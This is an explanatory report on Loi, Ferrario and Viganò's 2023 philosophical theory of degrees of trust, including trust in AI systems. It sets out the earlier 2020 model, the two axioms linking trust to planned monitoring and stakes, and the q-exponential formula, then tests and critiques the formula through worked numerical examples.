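# Loi, Ferrario and Viganò's mathematical analysis of the intensity of trust

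## Trust, monitoring and the authors' 2020 model of trust in AI

The intensity of trust is how much one party, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, to reach a particular goal. Michele Loi (Politecnico di Milano), Andrea Ferrario (ETH Zurich) and Eleonora Viganò (University of Zurich) proposed a definition of it and a formula for calculating it in *How much do you trust me?*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in May 2023. Their central idea is that trust is more intense when the trustor plans to use fewer resources to check the trustee, relative to what the trustor expects to gain.

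People often say that they trust one colleague more than another, or that they are losing trust bit by bit, but philosophers have mostly asked what must be in place for trust to exist at all. Loi and colleagues complain that the 2020 entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists dozens of works but none devoted to degrees of trust. The complaint is fair about full analyses, but the entry's 2017 version already included a passing remark suggesting that, past some threshold, more monitoring means less trust.

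### Reliance and trust

Reliance means depending on someone or something to reach a goal. Most philosophers think trust requires more than that, and in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that it also requires depending on the other person's good will. Suppose shoppers learn that someone has poisoned food at their local shop. They may keep buying there because they have no other choice, but they now rely on fear of the new security guards to deter poisoners, instead of trusting other people to mean them no harm.

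Trust also differs from mere reliance when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down. Baier's first approximation of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Other philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in different ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust requires a commitment from the trustee. A worker who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague's bad judgement of quantities. This reliance becomes trust only if the colleague has in some way committed to bringing the food.

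On most views, an AI system has no good will and cannot commit itself to anything. If trust requires either, the idea of trusting an AI system is hard to defend. Many philosophers conclude that talk of trusting AI is a category mistake. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper on vigilance towards AI, calls these philosophers "trust sceptics".

### Trust as saving on checks

Baier's later description of trust relies much less on good will. In a 2013 commentary on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, which Loi and colleagues quote, she wrote that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", and that to increase these is to display decreasing trust. Since one can economize a little or a lot, the wording already suggests that trust comes in degrees. It also departs from her 1986 paper, which treats the trustor's vulnerability as central to trust and going without checks as only one way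 of being vulnerable.

In *Trust and Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren offers an explanation of why checking conflicts with trusting. He draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's notion of a preemptive reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A soldier who accepts an order, for instance, stops weighing the considerations for and against it. Keren holds that reasons for trust are preemptive reasons not to act on one's wish to take precautions.

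Keren's main example is a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till and switches on the security camera before she goes out. She may sincerely believe that he is honest, but she does not really trust him, because she has guarded against the possibility that he is not. Whether the camera shows a lack of trust depends on why she uses it. Recording him only to make a training film shows no lack of trust, and if she is so nervous about him that she forgets to switch the camera on, its being off is no sign of trust. Keren adds that the extent of trust depends partly on how far the trustor sees herself as having reasons not to take precautions and acts on them. This is close to the 2023 idea, but without the numbers.

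Keren holds that the reasons must also come from a belief that the trustee is trustworthy. He imagines a captain who orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a certain private. The order gives the sergeant a preemptive reason not to take precautions, and he takes none, but this reason does not come from any belief about the private. Keren concludes that the sergeant need not trust the private.

Mariarosaria Taddeo had already included supervision in an equation in 2010, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*. The paper is about "e-trust" between artificial agents, such as programs that buy and sell on a network. Each agent calculates how often a potential trustee has succeeded at similar tasks, and trusts it only if the success rate is above a threshold. Trusting saves the trustor the effort of both performing the task and supervising the agent that does it.

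Taddeo maintains that e-trust is a property of a relation between two agents, rather than a relation itself. When a buyer purchases goods from a seller, for example, trust changes how the purchasing goes. Taddeo repeats the point for both humans and machines in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017). She argues that if trust were simply a relation between buyer and seller, trusting someone to sell honestly would also mean trusting them to be a good lawyer or astronaut. This argument only rules out trust that isn't tied to a particular task. A three-part relation, in which the buyer trusts the seller to deliver the goods, avoids the problem just as well. Loi and colleagues still adopted the idea of trust as a property, in their case a property of reliance.

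Taddeo's equation is y = (1 − 2x)³, where x is the share of its resources that the trustor uses and y is the level of e-trust. Trust is 1 when the trustor uses no resources, about 0.51 when it uses a tenth, 0.125 at a quarter and zero at a half. Beyond that it becomes distrust, which reaches −1 when the trustor uses all its resources. The power can be any odd number, and Taddeo uses a higher one for a friendlier environment, where a given amount of supervision should signal less trust. A power of 5 does lower the value at a tenth, to about 0.33. But when the trustor uses more than half its resources, a higher power raises the value. At three quarters it goes from −0.125 to about −0.03, so the same supervision counts as milder distrust.

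The shape of the curve is stipulated, and nothing in Taddeo's account of e-trust implies a cube in particular. Loi and colleagues also object that Taddeo does not explain how quantities as different as supervision and belief combine into a pure number, and that she leaves out what success is worth to the trustor.

Gordon (2022) argues in *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* that monitoring can help rebuild trust. In Gordon's example, a couple, Sam and Alice, try to stay together after Alice discovers Sam's affair. Sam's promises no longer reassure Alice much, so she needs concrete evidence that the affair is over, and checking is one way to get it. The example is convincing about the effect monitoring can have over time. It is weaker against the claim that someone who is checking is, to that extent, not trusting at that moment, since Alice checks because she does not yet trust Sam.

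### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

Before analysing degrees of trust, the three authors built a model of trust meant to cover both people and machines. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò 2019) presents this model. The paper appeared online in October 2019 and in the 2020 volume of *Philosophy & Technology*, so this report calls the model "the 2020 model". Its key term is "control", which means generating or processing further information about the trustee's reliability. The 2023 paper uses the broader term "monitoring", which also includes intervening to correct the trustee.

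The model starts from simple trust. X simply trusts Y if X is willing to rely on Y to do something for the sake of a goal, and plans to rely on Y without intentionally seeking or processing further information about whether Y can do it. X may already have information about Y, so X can simply trust Y today after investigating Y thoroughly last year.

Simple trust requires no belief about Y. Ferrario and colleagues wanted it to cover small children, who seem to trust their mothers without any theory of trustworthiness, and a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to the hotel though the two share no language. Sometimes there is no time to check, as when a manager under pressure hands a task to a new employee. *Caveat Usor* likens the approach to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude.

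Since the definition mentions neither good will nor commitment, it applies readily to AI, but it also covers much that other philosophers would call mere reliance. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by him and never looked into his reliability, seem to simply trust him under this definition. The 2023 paper excludes them by requiring a shared goal. Keren's sergeant also seems to qualify, as long as he really means to follow the order.

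Y is trustworthy for X, with respect to an action and a goal, if Y has properties that are objective reasons for X to simply trust Y, that is, to rely on Y without control. The reasons can be of many kinds, and Y needs no particular motive. Unlike Taddeo, the authors do not require Y to come with a guarantee. They think it is enough for X to believe, without being certain, that Y will do well enough unsupervised to make reliance worthwhile.

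Reflective trust is then the belief that Y is trustworthy. The belief can be false, and X can hold it with more or less confidence. Paradigmatic trust is simple and reflective trust together, and the authors suggest that this is what most people have in mind when they talk about trust. The two components can come apart, which gives four cases:

| | X believes that Y is trustworthy | X does not believe that Y is trustworthy |
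|---|---|---|
| X is willing to rely on Y without control | Paradigmatic trust | Deviant simple trust |
| X is not willing to rely on Y without control | Deviant reflective trust | No trust |

The child and the new employee's hurried manager can both be examples of deviant simple trust. For deviant reflective trust, Ferrario and colleagues imagine two co-workers whose countries have been at war. Each concludes from experience that the other is trustworthy but cannot overcome an instinctive suspicion, so both keep checking on each other. Unconscious racism or sexism could have the same effect. Ferrario and colleagues present the claim that people actually show these two kinds of trust as a psychological hypothesis, which they support with examples rather than experiments.

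### Diana and the end users

In the longest example, a company hires consultants to help build a product with an AI system at its core, such as health insurance that uses data from wearable devices. Alyssa, the company's project manager, trusts Bob, who leads the consultants, in the paradigmatic way. He has a good record, and she has stopped checking him on this kind of task. Bob is less sure of Charles, a young data scientist recommended by a director whose past recommendations were not always good. Bob relies on Charles only with a lot of control, which the authors count as distrust.

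Diana is the senior data scientist who trains, tests and deploys the system. Her type of trust in it depends on the goal. If the goal is to produce reliable personalised predictions, she can have paradigmatic trust, because she helped design the system, understands how it behaves and is willing to use it without more testing. If the goal is to serve the company's wider business aims, she doesn't know enough about the business to judge. If she goes along anyway because it is her job and the consultancy needs the work, she has deviant simple trust in the same system.

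End users usually know little about data science, and learning enough to assess the system would take them a lot of time and effort. The authors suggest that some users therefore rely on the system without checking it and without any real view on whether it is trustworthy. Others may weakly believe it is trustworthy because they know the company's brand, so their trust is weakly paradigmatic.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò call the effort of checking a pragmatic reason for trust, because it concerns the trustor's own well-being. Evidence that the system is accurate is an epistemic reason, because it bears on whether the system is trustworthy. Diana has much better access to this evidence than the end users do. The people with the least evidence can therefore also have the strongest practical incentive not to look for any, so their use of a system without checking it is poor evidence that it works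 well.

### Trustworthy for whom?

Ferrario and colleagues call a trustee absolutely trustworthy if the reasons to trust them hold for everyone, such as their competence at the task. A trustee is relatively trustworthy if the reasons depend on the trustor's situation, such as having no better option. For example, a family deep in debt that desperately needs childcare may have good reason to trust an unknown babysitter, while even a very rich family has reason to trust a good one.

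A company that has to cut costs and has no better alternative may likewise be correct in believing that a cheap, inaccurate AI system is trustworthy for it. A company that can afford a team of more accurate humans has no reason to use the system. This is why the authors conclude that relatively trustworthy AI "is not a meaningful moral goal". A developer could achieve it without improving the system, as long as the customers were desperate enough. The aim should often be to give people better alternatives, even if they then lose their reasons to trust the systems they now use.

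The conclusion seems right, but the argument for it is incomplete. Having no alternative gives the poor company a reason to rely on the cheap system, but not by itself a reason to rely on it *without control*, which the definition of trustworthiness requires. The company could use the system and check its output. The example works only if checking is also too expensive or not worth the money.

### What the model could not measure

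In the 2020 model, reflective trust comes in degrees, measured by the trustor's confidence in the trustee's trustworthiness, but simple trust does not, because the trustor either plans to rely without control or doesn't. A manager who plans to check one output in a thousand and a manager who plans to redo every calculation both lack simple trust, and the model provides no way to rank them. Yet the company example describes both control and trust as matters of degree. Bob needs a "significant amount" of control over Charles, and Diana may have "very little trust" in a model whose workings she cannot inspect, so she spends resources on monitoring it.

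Footnote 16 of the 2020 paper already contains most of what a graded measure of trust would need. In it, the authors argue against Taddeo that when one artificial agent assesses another, it should consider not only the probability of success but also the benefit to the trustor if the trustee succeeds, the harm if it fails, and the cost of controlling its performance. The 2023 paper measures how much the trustor trusts using these same factors, which the authors had earlier used to judge whether a trustee is trustworthy.

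## The 2023 definition of trust as a matter of degree

The graded theory took several years to reach print. In 2019 Ferrario and colleagues cited an unpublished manuscript, "the logic of trust", as the source of their three forms of trust, not of a way to measure trust. By 2020 a paper with the final title was on the preprint site SSRN. *Synthese* received its version in February 2021 and published it more than two years later. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) explain that the theory came from combining the 2020 model with Taddeo's graded account of trust.

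Loi and colleagues measure only one sense of "trusting more", the intensity of someone's trust in one trustee for one goal. They call the number of people someone trusts the breadth of trust, and the number of goals for which someone trusts one person its scope. Their theory covers trusting someone to achieve something, but not trusting that what someone says is true.

### Reliance on a shared goal

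X relies on Y, in the authors' sense, if three conditions hold:

- X and Y share a goal, which is what motivates the relation.
- X believes that the probability of reaching the goal is above zero and depends partly on Y's properties.
- The relation concerns that goal only, and ends when Y reaches it or X's delegation to Y breaks off early.

Kant's neighbours fail the first condition, because Kant had no intention of helping them set their clocks. If he had agreed to walk punctually for their benefit, they would have been relying on him. A sadistic manager who gives an employee an impossible task to humiliate him isn't relying on him either. The manager is certain the employee will fail, so she has already given up the goal she pretends to share.

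Loi and colleagues do not say whether Y must care about the goal or merely intend to reach it. Since they apply the theory to company employees, who may work mainly for the pay, intending to reach it is presumably enough. The properties in the second condition can include goodwill, but also competence, honesty or concern for reputation, so Y does not need any particular motive.

### Planned monitoring

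Monitoring includes finding out whether Y is succeeding and stepping in to correct things if not. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò take this description from Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2010 book *Trust Theory*. They count only activities that cost X something, and express the cost in money. If a professor supervises a doctoral student for three hours a week, for example, the cost is her pay for those hours. Sanctions count if X imposes them at her own expense after finding that Y has failed. Damage to Y's reputation that would follow from the failure anyway does not count.

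In the theory, m is the amount X plans, before the reliance begins, to spend on monitoring. It leaves out the cost of choosing whom to rely on. An employer who pays $10,000 for background checks and then leaves the new employee alone has spent nothing on monitoring.

It also leaves out changes of plan. If X becomes alarmed halfway through and starts checking everything, m stays at the planned amount, so X's trust, as defined, doesn't change. The change can appear only in the next reliance relation, which has a new goal and a new plan. Loi and colleagues treat long relationships as chains of such relations and present the fixed plan as a simplification. This is a serious limitation, because they motivate the theory partly by how people gain and lose trust, and people often lose trust in the middle of a job.

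### Stakes

The stakes are what X expects to gain from success minus what X expects to lose from failure:

S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

G is the gain if Y succeeds, L is the loss if Y fails, and p(m) is the probability X assigns to success when planning to spend m on monitoring. Suppose a publisher hires a translator and expects to gain $10,000 from a good translation and lose $5,000 from a bad one. If she is 80% confident of a good one, the stakes are 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $5,000 = $7,000. The stakes are positive if her confidence is above L/(G + L), which is one third here.

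In this formula, a larger possible loss makes the "stakes" lower, although people usually call a situation high-stakes when there is a lot to lose.

All three quantities are X's own estimates. The gain doesn't have to be selfish, since a doctor who cares about a patient gains something if the patient recovers. G and L include only the effects of reaching or missing the goal, so if someone forces X to rely on Y, the punishment that X avoids by complying is not part of G. X also doesn't subtract the cost of monitoring. A publisher with stakes of $7,000 who plans to spend $8,000 on monitoring still has positive stakes, although she expects to lose money overall.

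Experimental economists instead measure trust by how much money a player in the investment game puts at risk with another player whose behaviour she cannot control. Loi and colleagues reject this as a measure of trust in their sense, because monitoring cannot vary in the game.

### Confidence and perceived reliability

Confidence is a single number, the probability X gives to success under the monitoring she actually plans. The perceived reliability function is a curve that shows what her confidence would be for every possible amount of monitoring. If the publisher becomes more confident because she decides to pay a second reader to check the translation, she moves to another point on the same curve, and her opinion of the translator stays the same. If she becomes more confident because she reads an excellent earlier translation by the same person, and her plans don't change, the curve itself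 moves.

The curve also depends on the context, which is Loi, Ferrario and Viganò's term for factors unrelated to Y's reliability. In their example, a professor spends $30,000 worth of her time supervising a doctoral student. This may give a 60% chance of a successful dissertation but only a 5% chance that the student publishes in a top journal before graduating. The student and the spending are the same in both cases, but the second goal is harder.

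Prices and culture matter too. The same money buys more supervision where professors earn less, and more surveillance once cameras become cheaper. Workers in some societies respond well to supervision, while in others they resent and try to undermine it. G and L are also part of the context.

Loi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing degrees of trust only within a single context. The professor can compare her trust in two students who are writing similar dissertations, but she can't meaningfully say that she trusts one student more to finish than to publish. This restriction rules out many ordinary remarks about trust, such as a parent saying that she trusts the babysitter more for an evening than for a whole weekend.

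It isn't always clear what belongs to the context. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò count a general resentment of supervision as part of a society's culture, but one worker's resentment is also a property of that worker and affects how likely she is to succeed. Whether two workers from different societies can be compared depends on whether one treats resentment as part of the context or as a property of the worker.

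### The two axioms

Trust is then a property of any reliance relation with positive stakes. Within a fixed context, it satisfies two axioms:

- **M1:** If the perceived reliability function stays the same, the more X monitors Y, the less X trusts Y.
- **M2:** If monitoring stays the same, the higher the stakes, the more X trusts Y.

Under M2, more confidence means more trust for the same planned monitoring. G and L are part of the context and therefore fixed, so when monitoring is fixed as well, the stakes can rise only if X becomes more confident. M2 therefore does not imply that people trust more when more money is involved.

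Suppose the publisher is choosing between two translators, Ana and Ben. (Neither the case nor the figures come from the paper.)

| Planned monitoring | Confidence in Ana | Stakes with Ana | Confidence in Ben | Stakes with Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $4,000 | 75% | $6,250 |
| $500 | 80% | $7,000 | 90% | $8,500 |
| $1,000 | 90% | $8,500 | 95% | $9,250 |

If the publisher hires Ana and plans to spend $1,000 on checks instead of $500, her confidence rises from 80% to 90% and the stakes rise by $1,500, but by M1 she trusts Ana less. M2 doesn't apply, because monitoring has changed. The extra confidence comes from the extra checks, and her view of what Ana would do with any given amount of checking hasn't changed.

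With Ben, she needs only $500 of checks to be 90% confident of a good translation. By M2, she trusts Ben more than Ana when she spends $500 on checks for either, and by M1 she trusts Ana even less when she spends $1,000. So she trusts Ben more at $500 than Ana at $1,000, although she is equally confident in both cases. This seems right, since someone who is sure of a result only because she will check every page is mostly trusting her own checks.

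The axioms do not rank every pair of cases. If the publisher thinks Ben is more reliable than Ana but would spend $1,000 checking him and $500 checking her, M1 and M2 do not determine whether reliability or monitoring matters more. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò need a formula to rank such cases.

### Trust without trustworthiness

Loi and colleagues describe trustworthiness, roughly, as having characteristics that count in favour of both relying on someone and monitoring them less. They do not try to measure it, because how much X monitors Y can be a poor guide to how trustworthy Y is.

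In one of their cases, a trustee misunderstands feedback and forgets corrections. Supervising him would waste money, so X gives him simple tasks and accepts that he does them imperfectly. X leaves him alone because he is *not* very trustworthy. If he became more conscientious, supervision would be worth the money and X would have a reason to monitor him more.

In another case, someone threatens X to stop her from monitoring Y. The threat gives X a reason not to check, but that reason is unrelated to the goal she shares with Y, and she need not think Y any more trustworthy.

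Loi, Ferrario and Viganò conclude that trustworthiness cannot just be whatever makes monitoring a bad investment. The reasons involved must make it *fitting* not to monitor someone. For example, Y's conscientiousness should silence X's reasons for checking, not merely outweigh them. They doubt that anyone can explain this kind of reason without already using the concept of trust, and don't try to.

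They also deny that the perceived reliability function is a hidden measure of trustworthiness. The function includes X's confidence under very heavy monitoring, and confidence that someone will succeed under constant supervision is a reason to rely on them but not to trust them.

Loi and colleagues go further and allow for high trust in someone X does not believe to be highly trustworthy. This can happen when close monitoring is impossible, or when the stakes are higher with little monitoring than with a lot. Their later assumption that monitoring always raises confidence until it reaches certainty rules out the second case, because more monitoring would then never lower the stakes. They may have meant the stakes minus the cost of monitoring, which can be higher when X monitors less. They add that trust in an untrustworthy person will usually be low anyway, because X will have little confidence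 in success with any amount of monitoring she can manage.

### Does this still capture trust?

The threat case is a bigger problem than Loi, Ferrario and Viganò acknowledge. Suppose X planned to spend $1,000 on monitoring Y, but after the threat plans to spend nothing. Her view of Y's reliability has not changed, so by M1 she now trusts Y more. Their formula even assigns her full trust, as it does for anyone with positive stakes who plans no monitoring. Yet they say in a footnote that threats are not reasons for trust.

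Near the start of the paper, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò relate trust to how far X is *disposed* to monitor Y. This suggests a possible solution, which is to measure the monitoring X would plan without the threat, since she would still check on Y if she were free to. But their definition of monitoring uses her actual plan.

Keren would not count the threatened person as trusting, since he holds that a trustor must refrain from precautions because she believes the trustee is trustworthy. He also gives the example of Mrs Barnes, who has always suspected her faithful husband of cheating. After counselling she behaves exactly like a trusting wife and even feels optimistic about him, but she still has grave doubts and believes they are justified. Keren thinks that if Mr Barnes learned of her doubts, he could fairly complain that she does not really trust him.

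M2 partly accounts for this example, because Mrs Barnes's doubts lower her confidence, and less confidence with the same monitoring means less trust. But if she plans no monitoring and her stakes are positive, the formula still assigns her full trust, as it would a wife with no doubts.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò's main reply to Keren is that trustworthiness does not always provide a reason to monitor less, as the case of the inattentive trustee shows. This does not refute Keren, who can agree that X leaves the inattentive trustee alone for reasons other than trustworthiness and conclude that X does not trust the trustee. Loi and his colleagues also argue that an account of degrees of trust may legitimately focus on monitoring, even when decisions about monitoring are partly independent of beliefs about trustworthiness. That is a fair defence of measuring monitoring, but it leaves open whether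 the result measures trust.

The philosopher Hieronymi makes trust a matter of degree in a different way. On her "purist's" notion, X trusts another person to do something only to the extent that X "trustingly believes" the person will do it. A threat could then increase X's trust only if it also changed what X believed.

The 2023 definition describes an arrangement more convincingly than it describes someone's state of mind. It can distinguish a publisher who leaves a translator alone from one who checks every page, and it takes account of how well each publisher expects things to go. Keren and Hieronymi ask what the publisher thinks of the translator, which her spending plans show only in part.

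### What changed after 2020

Simple trust was all-or-nothing in the 2020 model. In the 2023 theory, trust is highest when a person relies without monitoring, and people who monitor have lower degrees of trust that depend on how much they monitor.

The 2023 definition also changes what reduces trust. In the 2020 model, control covered only gathering and processing information. A professor who rewrites a student's chapters without learning anything new about the student exercises no control in that sense, but her work counts as monitoring under the 2023 definition. Gathering information without using any resources could rule out simple trust in the 2020 model, but it does not count as monitoring in 2023.

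The 2023 definition also requires X to believe that success is possible and to expect to gain more than she loses. In 2020, the possibility of a positive payoff came up only in a footnote on the belief that someone is trustworthy, and simple trust needed no belief at all, so even small children could have it. Infants too young to hold the beliefs required in 2023 no longer count as trusting anyone, a consequence that Loi and colleagues do not discuss.

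Finally, believing that someone is trustworthy is no longer a form of trust in its own right. Under the 2020 account, the two co-workers from formerly warring countries had reflective trust even though they kept checking on each other. Under the 2023 definition, they have less trust than they would if they checked less. Ferrario and Loi still used the older categories of simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust in 2022, alongside the idea that trust falls as monitoring increases.

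## The formula for the intensity of trust, worked through and tested

The two axioms give only the direction in which trust changes. To get a number, Loi and colleagues add an assumption about how much trust is lost with each extra dollar of planned monitoring. If t is the level of trust, m the planned monitoring and S(m) the stakes, they assume that

dt/dm = −t^q / S(m), with t = 1 when m = 0

An extra dollar of monitoring therefore lowers trust by more when the stakes are low, and by less when little trust is left. The higher the free parameter q, the more slowly trust falls as monitoring rises. The starting value of 1 expresses the idea that full trust is trust without monitoring.

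Part of this assumption follows from the units. Trust is a pure number and monitoring is an amount of money, so the loss of trust per dollar must be a number divided by dollars. Dividing by the stakes gives these units, so Loi, Ferrario and Viganò's objection to Taddeo's pure number does not apply here. But infinitely many other expressions also have the right units. They chose a power of the stakes multiplied by a power of trust because they considered it the simplest, not because the axioms require it.

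To solve the equation, divide both sides by t^q and integrate from zero to the planned level of monitoring. For q above 1, the result is

t = [1 + (q − 1)I]^(−1/(q − 1)), where I = ∫₀^m dx/S(x)

With q = 2 this becomes t = 1/(1 + I). As q approaches 1, it tends to t = e^(−I), ordinary exponential decay.

The integral I adds up the planned dollars of monitoring, each divided by the stakes at that level of monitoring. If the stakes were $100,000 at every level, $20,000 of monitoring would give I = 0.2. Usually the stakes rise with monitoring, so the first dollars count for more than later ones. Trust therefore depends on how confident the trustor would have been at every lower level of monitoring, not just on her confidence at the level she chose.

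The formula can rank the two translators in the case that the axioms seemed to leave open, where Ben is more reliable but the publisher would spend $1,000 on checking him and only $500 on checking Ana. (This calculation is not in the paper.) If the publisher's confidence rises in a straight line between the levels given earlier, I is about 0.093 for Ana and 0.125 for Ben. With q = 2, the publisher's trust is 0.91 in Ana and 0.89 in Ben, so Ana's lighter monitoring narrowly outweighs her lower reliability. Any other value of q would give the same ranking, because a larger I always means less trust.

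Curves of this kind are called q-exponentials and come from statistical physics. *A Tsallis-like effective exponential delay discounting model and its implications* (2021) notes that many behavioural studies have used them too, mainly to describe how people value delayed rewards.

### Claire and her team

In the paper's main example, Claire, a CEO, relies on her employees to complete an innovation project. She expects to gain $150,000 if they succeed and lose $100,000 if they fail. She is 60% confident that they would succeed without monitoring, and she plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring.

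The formula also needs her confidence at every level in between. Loi and colleagues suggest a family of straight lines for cases where enough monitoring would make the trustor certain of success:

p(m) = (m + L + ε)/(G + L) up to m = G − ε, and p(m) = 1 from there on

Here ε is the stakes without monitoring. For Claire, that is 0.6 × $150,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 = $50,000. In this family the stakes are simply S(m) = m + ε until she reaches certainty, so at $65,000 they are $115,000 and her confidence is 86%. The integral also has a simple form:

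I = ln((m + ε)/ε) = ln(115,000/50,000) ≈ 0.83

With q = 2, Claire's trust is 1/(1 + 0.83), or about 0.55. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò interpret this as 55% of full trust. Claire is very confident that the project will succeed, but she plans so much monitoring that her trust is only slightly closer to full trust than to none.

That interpretation overstates how meaningful the scale is. Suppose Claire were certain of success without any monitoring but still planned to spend $65,000 on it. Her trust would be 1/(1 + 65,000/150,000), or 0.70, the highest possible score for that plan and gain when q = 2. The score also depends on the formula. In the linear family, the ratio S/(S + m) would put Claire's trust at 0.64. This ratio falls as monitoring rises and, for any given positive amount of monitoring, rises with the stakes.

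For goals that no amount of monitoring can make certain, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò offer a family of S-shaped logistic curves, p(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(m − s))). Because they require r and s to be positive, confidence without monitoring, 1/(1 + e^(rs)), is always below 50%. With Claire's gain and loss, it must also be above 40%, or the stakes would not be positive. The curves therefore cannot represent Claire, whose confidence without monitoring is 60%, or anyone else who thinks an unsupervised trustee will probably succeed. Allowing s to be zero or negative would fix this.

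### Measuring trust in a study

Loi and colleagues want researchers to use the formula in place of the usual trust surveys, which they think often ignore the philosophical debate about what trust is. Once a participant has estimated the gain and the loss, their procedure has four steps:

1. Ask whether enough monitoring would make success practically certain. If so, use the linear family, and otherwise the logistic one.
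2. Ask how confident the participant would be at particular levels of monitoring. The linear family needs one answer, confidence without monitoring, and the logistic family needs two.
3. Estimate q by asking how much the participant would trust the trustee at two very low levels of monitoring, such as $100 and $200.
4. Put the planned level of monitoring into the formula and calculate trust.

In Claire's case they skip the third step and set q = 2. The tests from here on apply the published formula to cases that the paper does not work out. With Claire's beliefs and plan unchanged, the choice of q makes a considerable difference. Her trust approaches 0.43 as q approaches 1, and is 0.55 at q = 2, 0.61 at q = 3 and 0.79 at q = 10. It approaches 1 as q keeps growing.

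Researchers who used one value of q for everyone could still rank participants, although the percentages would be arbitrary. If they estimate q separately for each person, as the third step suggests, even the ranking can depend on q, and two CEOs with identical beliefs and plans could get very different scores. That might be right if q reflected a real difference in how quickly people lose trust, but then researchers would need to estimate q accurately.

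The suggested method cannot provide a good estimate. It relies on how sharply the trust curve bends near zero monitoring, and over steps of $100 Claire's curve is almost straight:

| | Trust at $100 of monitoring | Trust at $200 of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| q → 1 | 99.8004% | 99.6016% |
| q = 2 | 99.8006% | 99.6024% |

The method is to subtract twice the trust at $100 from the trust at $200, then add 100%. The result differs between the two rows by only about 0.0004 of a percentage point, so Claire's answers would have to be accurate to about that amount. If she rounded them to the nearest tenth of a percent, q would be −1, although the formula requires it to be above 1. If she answered 99% to both questions, q would be 2,499.

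People do not answer such questions nearly that precisely. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, studied a large survey that asked older Americans for the percent chance of events such as losing their job or living to 75. On every question, at least about 93% of the answers were multiples of five. Around half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, which would help a little here, since Claire's answers are close to 100%. But even an answer to the nearest whole percent is 2,500 times too coarse.

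Larger steps would work better. Takahashi, Oono and colleagues (2008), in *Depressive patients are more impulsive and inconsistent in intertemporal choice behavior*, fitted a curve from the same family to choices between 100,000 yen later and a smaller amount now. Their q equals 2 minus the q used for trust. The delays ranged from one week to 25 years, long enough for different values of q to predict clearly different choices. Researchers could likewise ask Claire about her trust at $65,000 of monitoring. At that level, even an answer rounded to the nearest 5% could distinguish q = 1 from q = 2.

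A more basic problem would remain, because Claire has to report her level of trust, which is the quantity the formula is supposed to measure. Takahashi and his co-authors inferred q from choices, so nobody had to report a discount rate. If Claire can report her trust reliably, researchers could just ask how much she trusts her team under her actual plan. The formula could still be useful for prediction, since researchers could estimate q from her answers at some levels of monitoring and check whether the formula predicts her answers at others.

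### Full trust with little confidence

The integral is zero when m is zero, so anyone with positive stakes who plans no monitoring has full trust. For Claire's project, the stakes are positive only if confidence is above 40%.

Suppose a CEO plans no monitoring and is 41% confident of success without it. Her stakes are only $2,500, but under the formula she has full trust. A second CEO is 99% confident of success without monitoring but plans to spend $1,000 on it. With q = 2, his trust is 0.993, slightly lower than hers.

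Confidence affects how fast trust falls once monitoring begins. If the doubtful CEO also planned to spend $1,000, her trust would drop to 0.75. But confidence makes no difference when there is no monitoring, so M2, under which higher stakes should mean more trust, fails in that case.

The cause is the starting value t(0) = 1. One could start the curve lower for people with lower stakes, for instance at S(0)/G, which is one third for Claire and less than 2% for the doubtful CEO. But that would mean giving up the idea that trust without monitoring is always full trust.

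### Monitoring that exactly pays for itself

At the start of the example, Claire wants to know the minimum amount of monitoring she needs to trust her employees. She cannot get this minimum from the formula, because trust is highest when she does not monitor at all. Her expected profit does not help her choose either.

In the linear family, each dollar of monitoring adds one dollar to the stakes. After subtracting the cost of monitoring, Claire expects to gain $50,000 whether she spends nothing, $65,000 or $100,000. As her spending rises from zero to $100,000, her trust falls from 1 to 0.48 (with q = 2), although her expected profit stays the same. Spending more than $100,000 is wasted because she is already certain of success.

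Something else must then explain why she chose $65,000, and her attitude to risk is an obvious candidate. Without monitoring, she has a 60% chance of gaining $150,000 and a 40% chance of losing $100,000. If she spends $100,000 on monitoring, she is sure of a net $50,000. A cautious CEO would prefer the certain profit and so score lower on trust than a bolder one with the same opinion of the team. Many philosophers connect trust with accepting risk, so this need not be a mistake. But a researcher could not conclude that a CEO who scored lower than another thought less of her employees.

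The exact match between spending and stakes comes from the slope of the lines, which Loi, Ferrario and Viganò stipulate. For Claire's project, every $1,000 of monitoring adds 0.4 percentage points of confidence, whoever is on the team. The linear family therefore excludes both the forgetful trustee from their discussion of trustworthiness, on whom supervision has almost no effect, and a team that improves quickly with a little guidance. Researchers could easily check whether the line fits by asking Claire how much monitoring would make her certain. If her answer is far from $100,000, the linear family is wrong for her.

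### When reliability curves cross

Lines in the linear family never cross, so a team that is more reliable without monitoring is at least as reliable at every other level of monitoring. Real teams can differ in more complicated ways. Suppose Claire could give the same project to another team that does badly without monitoring but responds very well to it. The stakes would be $10,000 with no monitoring and would rise linearly to $120,000 at $65,000 of monitoring.

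| | Original team | Other team |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence without monitoring | 60% | 44% |
| Confidence at $65,000 | 86% | 88% |
| Stakes at $65,000 | $115,000 | $120,000 |
| Trust at $65,000 (q = 2) | 0.55 | 0.41 |

By M2, Claire should trust the other team more, because monitoring is the same and the stakes are higher. But according to the formula she trusts it less, because the integral includes all the lower levels of monitoring, and at most of them the other team is less reliable.

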